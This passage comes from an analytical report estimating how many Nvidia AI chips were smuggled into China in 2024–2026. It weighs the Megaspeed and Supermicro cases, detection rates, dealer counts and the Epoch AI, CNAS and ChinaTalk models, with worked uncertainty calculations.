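The evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported more chips than Nvidia found in its data centres. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected the data centres and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Most of these seem to be Blackwells, so together they amount to about 111,000 H100e.

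The missing chips may be in warehouses, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in December 2025 it had checked more warehouses and found missing hardware there, without saying how much. Megaspeed also imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, in November 2025. If Bloomberg's 136,000 includes those chips and they arrived after Nvidia's inspections, they account for about a third of the gap.

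Other findings make the gap look more suspicious. Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found it was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia did not know about those chips, its inspectors could have found everything on their list and still missed 50,000. Nvidia also named eight data centre operators it had visited, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If those two are right, fewer than 86,000 chips may be where Nvidia thought they were, and the number missing could be higher than the maximum in Epoch AI's model.

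In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The presence of Blackwells in Shanghai is strong evidence of smuggling, but the site's link to Huang is much weaker evidence that the chips came from Megaspeed's stock.

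The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officers in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation (US Department of Justice, *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, 2026). No charges against Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told congressional investigators that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (ABC News, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026).

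On balance, the news since April makes it more likely that a large part of the 50,000 went to China, but nobody has shown how large. Malaysia may be able to narrow down the number. Its trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

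### Newer and missing cases

Singapore's case involving the company Aperia has grown since Epoch AI compiled its list. Police have now charged five people and six companies, and allege that two firms obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips, roughly three-quarters of Epoch AI's figure for Aperia. The charges concern fraud in buying the servers, so convictions would not prove that the chips reached China. Early investigations traced the servers only as far as Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

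Two other prosecutions are too recent to be on the list. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, or nearly 10,000 chips at the price in the Supermicro case. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips. Of these servers, 74 allegedly entered China, carrying about 600 chips. Together the two cases would add about 7% to Epoch AI's chip count, or less if some of the shipments took place in 2026, after the period the count covers.

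Epoch AI's list may also leave out some older cases. Allen's testimony describes eight H100 smuggling networks that reporters at The Information interviewed in mid-2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Apart from Supermicro and Megaspeed, the list has only five cases that large, so at least three networks seem to be missing, unless they were reselling servers that the Supermicro case already covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that such overlaps are hard to rule out.

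### Stopping chips and finding out later

Authorities can intercept chips on their way to China, usually by seizing them, or they can find out about a shipment after it arrives. A total of smuggled chips should include only those that arrived, so Epoch AI leaves out attempts it knows failed.

In the Janford Realtor case in Florida, prosecutors say the defendants used a fake property company to ship 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. Epoch AI counts only the 400 A100s.

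By the same rule, the servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026 add nothing to the total, but they give a rough idea of how rarely customs officers catch smugglers. The two seizures came to 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each held eight. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. If they moved as many in 2026, Malaysia intercepted about 0.3% of them. Other countries' seizures would raise that share, but probably not close to 25%.

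### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is about 25%. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

Epoch AI argues that fraud is a better model for chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. When police catch a company that has been diverting servers, its invoices and messages can reveal years of earlier shipments, far more than police learn from seizing a package of cocaine. In the Supermicro case, one investigation uncovered a scheme going back to 2023. Drug smugglers do also hide goods from customs, and using drug seizures as the model would suggest a lower detection rate and therefore a higher estimate of smuggled chips.

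This argument is convincing for large schemes run through companies, which leave a lot of paperwork, but less so for a trader who carries a few chips in a suitcase and gets paid in cash. If such traders together smuggle many chips, the rate for drugs may be more accurate. CSIS's argument that people underestimate smuggling also suggests a lower rate.

The comparison with tax evasion has another weakness. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion their ordinary checks miss. Nobody can check the borrowed rate this way for chips, because there is no register of chip owners to sample from.

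### Doing the division

The next table divides two totals by different detection rates. The first is the full 282,000 H100e. The second, about 153,000 H100e, discounts doubtful allegations in roughly the way Epoch AI does. It is the sum of the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro (106,000) and Megaspeed (56,000) and 30,000 for the other cases, multiplied by 80%, Epoch AI's median for how accurate the reporting is.

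| Detection rate | All allegations (H100e) | After discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's published median for this half of its study is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference between 530,000 and the 1.1 million in the table comes from the discounts. The rest probably comes from an inconsistency in Epoch AI's detection rate. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. If the rate is lognormal, the wider range has a median of 28% and the narrower range has a median of 24.5%, which matches the figure in the note.

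The published results fit the wider range better. Dividing 153,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, and including the uncertainty about the allegations gives an interval of roughly 170,000 to 1.6 million. The narrower range would give a median a little above 600,000 and a lower bound of about 230,000. Epoch AI therefore probably ran its model with the wider range, 10% to 80%, but quoted the median of the narrower one. The difference changes the median estimate by about 15%, which is small for an interval that spans a factor of nine.

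The discounts also mean that the true total could be lower than the 282,000 H100e in known cases. Epoch AI thinks the total is almost certainly above 300,000, but a lognormal curve that fits its diversion results gives about a one in five chance that it is below 300,000. Epoch AI's confidence must come partly from the evidence about Chinese sellers, which raises its combined estimate to 660,000.

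### How much one case matters

The discounted estimate at a 25% detection rate depends heavily on Megaspeed, a company that nobody has charged. The estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e if investigators proved that Megaspeed diverted nothing, and rise to about 790,000 if they proved that all 50,000 chips went to China.

The timing of an indictment can matter even more. The Supermicro case accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and prosecutors announced the charges only a few weeks before the study came out. If Epoch AI had published in February 2026 with the same detection rate and no discounts, its estimate would have been half as large, even though smugglers would have moved the same number of chips.

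This happens because dividing by 25% multiplies every newly discovered chip by four. Suppose prosecutors uncover another scheme from 2025 as large as the Supermicro one. If the analyst keeps the rate at 25%, the undiscounted estimate rises by about 560,000 H100e, from 1.1 million to 1.7 million. But the old estimate already included about 850,000 undetected H100e. If the new scheme was part of that, the total should stay at 1.1 million and the detection rate should rise to about 37%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, since finding a second scheme that large would make a third more likely.

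Using one detection rate for every case also ignores how large each scheme is. Large operations are probably easier to find, because more people know about them and their orders attract attention. If investigators eventually detect 60% of the chips in very large schemes but only 10% of those in smaller ones, then without discounts Supermicro and Megaspeed would imply 420,000 H100e and the other ten cases 300,000, or 720,000 in total instead of 1.1 million. These rates are invented, but the example shows that the smaller cases could matter far more than their share of the chips on the list suggests.

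### More smuggling or better policing

The number of cases has grown quickly. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office in January 2025. But a rise in cases can mean that smugglers are moving more chips or that investigators are catching a larger share of them. If known cases cover 40,000 chips one year and 80,000 the next, smuggling may have doubled from 160,000 to 320,000 chips while the detection rate stayed at 25%, or it may have stayed at 160,000 while the detection rate rose to 50%.

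The prosecutions brought in 2026 are mostly evidence about smuggling in earlier years. The Supermicro charges of March 2026 concern a scheme that began in 2023, and the Singaporean charges of November 2026 concern purchases that ended in February 2025. Sorting cases by when the smuggling took place is therefore more useful than sorting them by when prosecutors brought charges. Even then, the count for the latest years will always be too low, because investigators have not finished with them.

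Detection also depends on whether officials follow up on reports of smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Since that dispute became public, Congress has questioned Nvidia's chief executive and the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness. This attention could lead to many more cases in 2027 even if smugglers are moving fewer chips.

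## What can sellers inside China reveal?

Most smuggled chips seem to reach their final owners through dealers, and because Chinese law allows the trade, many dealers advertise. An analyst can count the dealers, estimate how many chips the average dealer sells in a year, and multiply the two. If some chips never pass through a dealer, the analyst divides the result by the share that does. For example, 70 dealers selling an average of 1,500 chips each would sell 105,000 a year. If they handled 80% of the trade, the total would be about 131,000.

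### Counting the sellers

Most of the evidence on the number of sellers comes from two newspaper investigations in the summer of 2024. In July, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia chips. Buyers could usually get them within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to the news site Semafor.

In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor in Shenzhen told its reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time (Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*). Another business owner said he had recently moved servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed a message arranging the $103 million delivery.

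The reporters spoke to only 25 of the Journal's 70 sellers and 11 of the Times's 100. Grunewald and Fist describe the 25 as verified, but the Journal's own wording, quoted by Epoch AI, is "direct contact", and a seller could answer a message without having any chips.

Grunewald and Fist also searched the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD.com and the forum Baidu Tieba, which people use as an informal marketplace. They looked only for H100s and H200s, and checked each result by hand. They found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for cards, which hold one chip each. The number of sellers was close to the Journal's 70.

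### A stock of 100,000 chips

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had. Server sellers averaged about 1,200 chips and card sellers about 400. Multiplying these averages by the 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400 chips, close to CNAS's figure of roughly 100,000 H100s implied by the listings in December 2024.

CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable". The calculation applies averages from one forum to listings on all three sites, and those averages may be too high because dealers with only a few chips have little reason to disclose how many they have. Some sellers may also be advertising chips they do not have yet. One Shenzhen vendor told the Times he could order chips for delivery in two weeks, so his stock could belong to a supplier and be advertised by several other dealers too.

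Another estimate from 2024 makes the dealers' figure of 100,000 H100s for sale look too high. A Chinese start-up founder put the total in the whole country at more than 100,000. If both numbers were roughly right, nearly every H100 in China was for sale. More likely, the sellers exaggerated or the founder's guess was far too low.

Even an accurate count of the chips in stock would not show how many are smuggled in a year, because that also depends on how quickly dealers sell and replace them. A stock of 100,000 chips would mean 400,000 sales a year if dealers sold out every three months, but only 100,000 if selling out took a year. Grunewald and Fist sensibly treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, and do not use the 100,000 figure in their model.

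### Contracts, tenders and repair shops

The best evidence on sales volume is a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, which found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips had entered China in three months. The newspaper relied on company filings, people with direct knowledge of the deals, and sales contracts, which are better evidence than vendors' claims. Reuters could not verify the report (The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*).

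One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the $1 billion, or about 9,600 of 24,000 chips at the average price Epoch AI assumes for these sales. The average volume per seller therefore depends heavily on whether investigators find the few largest dealers.

Procurement documents provide more information about buyers. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 of them and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government records to trace a network of 374 companies and institutions. The 374 include buyers and shell companies, and some of the chips were A800s and H800s, which may have been lawful imports, so the figure is not a count of sellers. Still, the size of the network suggests that the 70 or so sellers who advertise online are only part of the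 market.

Repair shops offer a check that does not depend on dealers' claims about what they sell. Around a dozen Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips by July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One company could repair up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200. Both said they mostly repaired H100s. Industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

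If all 12 companies averaged 350 repairs a month, they would fix about 50,000 chips a year. If half of those were H100s, and between a fifth and a half of all H100s needed repair each year, China would have had roughly 50,000 to 125,000 H100s. This estimate is very rough. It could be too high, because the two companies gave their maximum output and the other ten may be much smaller, or too low, because many recently smuggled chips would not have broken yet. Still, it makes a total of only a few thousand H100s hard to believe.

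### The CNAS model for 2024

Grunewald and Fist's main model for 2024 has two inputs:

| Input | Range | Middle of the range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 38 to 150 | 75 | About 70 known sellers, roughly halved and doubled |
| Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 | 130 | Average in press reports at the bottom, larger regular orders at the top |

The midpoints of the two ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, together give about 118,000 chips a year. The range for sellers is a 90% interval. If the range for sales is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI treats it, a simulation gives a 90% interval of roughly 19,000 to 750,000 chips.

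The published median is about 140,000, and ChinaTalk gives the 90% interval as roughly 17,500 to 780,000. The median is higher than 118,000 mainly because Grunewald and Fist assigned a 20% chance to large-scale smuggling by cloud companies.

Their model has no separate deduction for double counting. Instead, they widened the range for sellers to cover fake sellers and companies with several online shops, which make the count too high, and dealers who do not advertise or whom the searches missed, which make it too low. A range on both sides of 70 is therefore reasonable. But adding the cloud companies could count some chips twice. If a cloud company in Malaysia diverts servers and sells them through a dealer in Shenzhen, those servers are already in the dealer's sales.

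The most important judgement in the model is how many chips each seller moves in a year. Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports that the average was about 200, but they used that as the bottom of their range, and the middle of the range is nearly eight times higher. At 200 chips each, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 a year.

They went higher because a few sellers are far larger than the rest. Reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and more professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. The Financial Times report, which came out a month after their paper, supports this reasoning. If each seller moved 200 chips a year, it would take 480 of them to sell 24,000 chips in three months. But that evidence is from 2025, when the American ban on the H20 had pushed up demand, so sales per seller may have been lower in 2024.

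The range for this input is also wide because reporters usually learn the size of an order but not how often orders come in. A dealer who fills a 250-chip order once a quarter sells 1,000 chips a year, and one who fills it every week sells 13,000. Learning the exact number of sellers would help much less, narrowing the interval for the total from a factor of about 40 to about 31.

Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" smugglers brought at least 100,000 chips into China in 2024. That claim is stronger than their model supports, because a lognormal curve that fits their results gives roughly a 40% chance that the number was below 100,000.

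### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

At ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria ran a similar simulation for 2025, with 200,000 random draws. He adjusted it for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report. His median estimate was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000.

The median estimate was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which raised the median by 30%. Some increase was reasonable, but the earlier estimate was already meant to include undetected schemes.

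Zakaria's interval is probably too narrow. Its upper bound is about three times its lower bound, compared with 45 times for the 2024 estimate he started from, and he had no count of sellers or sales for 2025 to justify the narrower range. He warned readers not to take the results "as gospel".

To get a total for both years, Zakaria added 140,000 H100e for 2024, treating every chip in the CNAS estimate as equal to an H100. But Grunewald and Fist had assumed in that estimate that about a third of the chips were A100s. Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower Zakaria's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

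### Epoch AI's resale estimate

The resale half of Epoch AI's study follows the CNAS model but changes several inputs. It keeps the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because reporters had published less about the number of sellers that year. It generally keeps the CNAS range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per seller per year.

For the months of the H20 ban, Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers, with a 1% chance that a seller's annual rate exceeds 40,000 chips. It chose this figure with Gate of the Era in mind, since 9,600 chips in three months is about 38,000 a year.

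Epoch AI also changed how the simulation draws sales. If each run draws one average volume and applies it to every seller, the 2024 inputs give the median of 118,000 chips and the very wide interval described above. If each run instead drew a separate volume for each seller, nearly every run would include a few very large sellers, so the total would stay close to the number of sellers times the mean volume of about 2,700 chips. The median would rise to roughly 200,000 chips, and the 90% interval would shrink to between about 100,000 and 420,000.

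Epoch AI's method lets sales vary between sellers and adds a shared factor that raises or lowers sales across the whole market. This is more realistic than modeling only one kind of variation, since a customs crackdown would hurt most sellers at once, while some would still sell far more than others. But this choice of method can make Epoch AI's median higher than CNAS's without any new evidence about sellers.

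Finally, Epoch AI estimates that 82% (90% interval 57% to 96%) of smuggled chips pass through middlemen whom reporters could find, and scales up the total to include the rest. This gives about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined (90% interval 230,000 to 2.3 million).

### Boasts, duplicates and hidden buyers

Sellers have reason to exaggerate, because a dealer who claims 2,000 chips looks more reliable than one who admits to having 20. If only the 25 sellers the Journal contacted were real and the average volume was right, the CNAS figure of 118,000 would fall to about 39,000. Dealers who never advertise would offset some of that drop. Exaggerated sales figures are harder to correct for, since the model's range for volume comes largely from what sellers told reporters.

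Double counting can also happen when every seller is honest. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes meeting middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. If an importer sells 500 chips to a wholesaler, who sells them to a dealer, who sells them to a laboratory, adding up the three companies' sales gives 1,500 chips. Neither model divides by the number of times a chip changes hands. If the average chip passed through two of the sellers in the count, the true total would be half the estimate. An analyst could avoid this by counting only sales to final users, but reporters often cannot tell who the final user is.

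Estimates based on sellers can also be too low because they miss buyers who bypass the market. A large technology company could set up its own shell company abroad and never deal with a Shenzhen vendor. Semafor notes that the Journal's sellers did not have enough chips for a tech giant, so the largest buyers had a reason to buy elsewhere.

Epoch AI thinks most chips go through middlemen, partly because all known diversion cases involved them. This evidence is weak because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, journalists can find a dealer looking for customers much more easily than a scheme inside one company. If dealers handled half the chips instead of 82%, the resale estimate would rise from 700,000 to about 1.1 million H100e. Uncertainty about sales per seller affects the estimate more, but this increase could offset much of the double counting.

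### Combining the two halves

Epoch AI's diversion estimate, which starts from known cases and a guessed detection rate, is about 530,000 H100e. In each simulation run, Epoch AI draws a random total from this estimate and another from the resale estimate, then takes a weighted average. It gives diversion more weight because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Weights of 60% on diversion and 40% on resale reproduce this result almost exactly if the draws are independent.

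Averaging the two estimates narrows the interval because a very low average usually requires both draws to be low. A draw from either estimate has a 5% chance of falling below the bottom of that estimate's interval, but if the draws are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%. Similarly, a high draw from one estimate is usually partly offset by a lower draw from the other. Because both distributions are skewed, averaging also raises the median, so the published figure is 660,000 even though the weighted average of the two medians is about 600,000.

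The diversion and resale halves estimate the same number, so averaging them can mislead if one is wrong. Suppose the diversion half gives 250,000 and the resale half gives 1.2 million. The average, with 60% of the weight on diversion, is 630,000, but if the diversion half is right, the true number is 250,000. A mixture is better because it allows for one method being wrong. In each run, the computer picks one half at random, with a 60% chance of picking diversion, and uses that half's draw unchanged.

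If the two halves were independent measurements of the same total, an analyst could instead multiply the two probability curves together. This favours totals that both halves consider plausible, and gives an even narrower interval than averaging. The next table compares the methods, using lognormal curves that approximate Epoch AI's two halves:

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
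| Averaging independent draws (as published) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Averaging draws that rise and fall together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Mixture | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| Multiplying the curves | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

The diversion and resale estimates are not independent. Five of the 12 cases in the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers in the Financial Times report may be the ones prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products, along with some from Dell and Asus. If a journalist exaggerated one of these stories, both estimates could be too high.

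The mixture is therefore more defensible than the published average. It lowers the central estimate by only about a tenth but widens the interval, so that the top is about ten times the bottom instead of five and a half times.

### Why 2025 sales may not carry over to 2026

Gray-market prices have risen sharply since reporters collected most of this evidence. In the cases from 2023 and 2024 that Grunewald and Fist reviewed, smuggled chips typically sold for about 1.3 times the manufacturer's price. By June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling, prices for five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). In November, dealers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale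 in China*).

The number of chips behind a sales figure in dollars depends on these prices. In mid-2025, $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips. At $3.4 million for eight B300s, it would buy about 2,400. If another $1 billion in sales were reported in 2026, it might represent only a tenth as many chips.

Counting offers could also mislead. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers put thousands of B300s up for sale after the United States restricted remote access in November 2026. Those chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, so the offers do not show that the chips ever entered China. One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Any chips he brings into China and then sends abroad count towards the number smuggled in, but they do not add to the stock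 that Chinese companies can use.

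## Why are the ranges so wide, and have they held up?

Analysts make nearly every estimate of smuggled chips by multiplying a few uncertain numbers, so the total is more uncertain than any one of them. This explains most of the width of the published ranges. The rest comes from doubt about whether the analysts multiplied the right quantities. Calculation can't resolve that doubt, but later evidence suggests that the forecasts some analysts made in 2023 were too low.

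### How uncertain inputs combine

Suppose a quantity is lognormal and an analyst's 95% interval for it runs from L to U. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. On the logarithmic scale the interval is therefore 3.92 standard deviations wide, and one standard deviation, or the spread, is:

spread = ln(U/L) ÷ 3.92

For a 90% interval the divisor is 3.29. When the analyst multiplies several independent inputs, their logarithms add up, and so do the squares of their spreads:

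total spread = √(spread₁² + spread₂² + …)

Grunewald and Aird's 2023 estimate for cloud companies that act as fronts is a good test. They put the number of fronts between 0.4 and 14, a factor of 35, which gives a spread of 0.91. They thought each front would buy between 1,000 and 60,000 chips a year, a factor of 60, which gives a spread of 1.04. The total spread is √(0.91² + 1.04²), or 1.38.

The middle estimate is about 14,400 chips, after allowing for the 20% that each front keeps and the 2% lost on the way. With a spread of 1.38, the 95% interval runs from one-fifteenth of that estimate to 15 times it, or about 950 to 216,000 chips. The published interval is 900 to 210,000, so these two guesses explain nearly all of its width. Including uncertainty about the share of chips each front diverts would raise the spread only to 1.40.

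A more detailed model is not necessarily more precise. If each input has an interval spanning a factor of 10, multiplying two independent inputs gives an estimate that spans a factor of 26, and multiplying four gives one that spans a factor of 100. Breaking an unknown number into parts helps only if the analyst knows the parts much better than the whole.

The formula also assumes that its inputs are independent. If weak enforcement lets smugglers run more fronts and place larger orders, those two inputs will rise together. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would widen the interval to about 500 to 400,000 chips. But smugglers with many fronts might keep each order small to avoid notice, and a correlation of −0.5 would narrow the interval to between 2,100 and 99,000 chips. Nobody has the data to determine which of these correlations is closer to the truth.

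### The input that matters most

Because the formula squares the spreads, the most uncertain input largely determines how wide the range is. If Grunewald and Aird had known exactly how many chips each front would buy, the top of their 95% interval would have been 35 times the bottom, instead of about 226 times. Knowing the exact number of fronts would have reduced the ratio less, to 60.

The table below applies the same calculation to three estimates, using 90% intervals throughout.

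| Estimate | Most important input | Factor spanned now | Factor spanned if that input were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fronts, 2025 | Chips bought per front | 95 | 20 |
| Sellers in China, 2024 | Chips sold per seller | 40 | 4 |
| Known cases, 2024 and 2025 | Detection rate | 9 | 2 |

The most extreme case is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. That range has a spread of 0.63, while Epoch AI's whole estimate from known cases has a spread of 0.66, so this one guess accounts for about nine-tenths of the squared spread. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about what Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed sent to China. Even if a trial established the exact number of chips in both cases, the interval would barely narrow unless the trial also produced evidence about how many schemes go undetected.

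### Why the average exceeds the median

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e raised to half the squared spread, so with a spread of 1.38, the mean is about 2.6 times the median. The cloud-front estimate has a median of 14,400 chips, which gives a mean of about 37,000. The true number has only about a one in four chance of being above that mean.

The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly as the interval widens. Grunewald and Aird's overall estimate for 2025 has a median of 5,500 chips and a spread of 1.84, so its mean is about 30,000, even though they gave only a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 has a much narrower interval, so its mean is only about a fifth above its median.

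A report that gives a mean can seem to contradict one that gives a median, even if the analysts agree. The mean depends more than the median on the largest values the analyst considers plausible, which are usually the hardest to judge. Lowering the largest plausible order in the cloud-front model from 60,000 chips to 30,000 would cut the median by 29% and the mean by 40%.

### Doubt about the model itself

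The calculation so far depends on the model being right. Grunewald and Aird warned that their intervals for the two smuggling routes left out uncertainty about the model's structure and assumptions. They also mentioned possible errors in the data or code.

They tried to include this doubt in their overall interval of 150 to 200,000 chips, but the interval hardly reflects it. They estimated 10 to 190,000 chips for shell companies and 900 to 210,000 for cloud fronts, so each end of the overall interval falls between the corresponding ends for the two routes. The upper end is lower than the one for cloud fronts alone. An analyst who seriously doubted the model, or who thought smugglers might use both routes at once, should have set it higher.

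Grunewald and Fist addressed the problem more explicitly in their estimate for 2024. They gave a 5% chance that their framework was "completely off" and represented it as noise spread over many possible outcomes. If all of that noise fell outside their 90% interval, split evenly between the two ends, each end would move outwards by about 40%. If they had given a 10% chance instead, the ends would depend almost entirely on how they distributed the noise. The width of the interval therefore depends heavily on how much an analyst trusts the model, which nobody can measure.

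Revisions give a rough idea of how far to trust the estimates. The middle of the cloud-front estimate rose nearly sixfold between 2023 and 2025. The new value was still inside the original interval, but that is a big change for a model with the same structure and one of the same authors.

### Putting the estimates side by side

The next table lists the published estimates, with medians followed by intervals in brackets. The 2023 papers used 95% intervals, but the table shows them as 90% intervals for comparison with later work. For example, Grunewald and Aird's published range of 150 to 200,000 chips for 2025 becomes 270 to 112,000. Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 keeps its original range.

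| Period | Source | Method | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, around 2023 | Pollack | Share of A100 production | 50 (0 to 15,000) | – |
| One year, around 2023 | Grunewald and Aird, revising Pollack | Share of A100 production | 2,000 (20 to 21,000) | – |
| 2023 | Grunewald and Aird | Judgement | Hundreds (40 to 3,300) | – |
| 2024, if smugglers tried | CNAS (2023) | Possible routes | 12,500 (no interval) | – |
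| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | Sellers and cloud fronts | 140,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Known cases and sellers | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, if smugglers tried | Grunewald and Aird | Shell companies only | 1,500 (20 to 86,000) | – |
| 2025, if smugglers tried | Grunewald and Aird | Cloud fronts only | 14,000 (1,400 to 136,000) | – |
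| 2025, if smugglers tried | Grunewald and Aird | Overall judgement | 5,500 (270 to 112,000) | – |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | Projection from 2024 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Known cases and sellers | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| 2024 and 2025 | ChinaTalk | Sum of two years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
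| 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI | Known cases and sellers | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |
| 2026 | Grunewald | Forecast | 20,000 B300-equivalents (2,000 to 100,000) | About 50,000 (5,000 to 250,000) |

The table leaves out the figures derived from the Malaysian customs gap and from China's official computing capacity, because neither has a real probability interval.

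Estimates of how fast smuggling grew depend heavily on the unit. From Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 to Epoch AI's for 2025, the median estimate doubles in chips but grows almost fivefold in H100e. Epoch AI's figures, which use the same method for both years, show growth of about 66% in chips and a tripling in H100e.

Comparing a multi-year total with a single-year estimate is just as misleading. Epoch AI's total of 663,000 H100e is more than six times Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 103,000 for 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for that year alone is only about 50% higher than theirs.

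Percentages of China's computing power are also hard to compare. Grunewald and Fist estimated that, of the computing power China acquired in 2024, smuggled chips provided 6% of the capacity for running AI models and 10% of the capacity for training them. Epoch AI's figure of roughly a third is a share of all the computing power China had by the end of 2025. The estimates also count weaker chips differently. Grunewald and Fist assumed that an H20 achieves 80% of its peak speed when running models, compared with 12% for an H100. An H20's peak speed is only about a sixth of an H100's, so under these assumptions the two chips run models at about the same speed. Counting in H100e would give the same H20s a much smaller share of the total, and smuggled chips a larger one.

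### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

CNAS argued in 2023 that smuggling was small but would probably grow, and it was right about that. The numbers did less well.

Grunewald and Aird's 2023 paper gave a median of 12,500 chips for 2024. Grunewald and Fist's later median was 140,000, about 11 times as high. A median should be too low half the time, so the size of the miss matters more than the fact that it was low. The 2023 paper gave no interval for its 2024 figure, but if the spread was the same as for its overall estimate, the forecast would have implied about a 9% chance of 140,000 chips or more.

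The forecast for 2025 did worse. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips is 40% above the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval, and their curve implies only about a 1 in 60 chance of a number that high. It implies only about a 5% chance of reaching even 110,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

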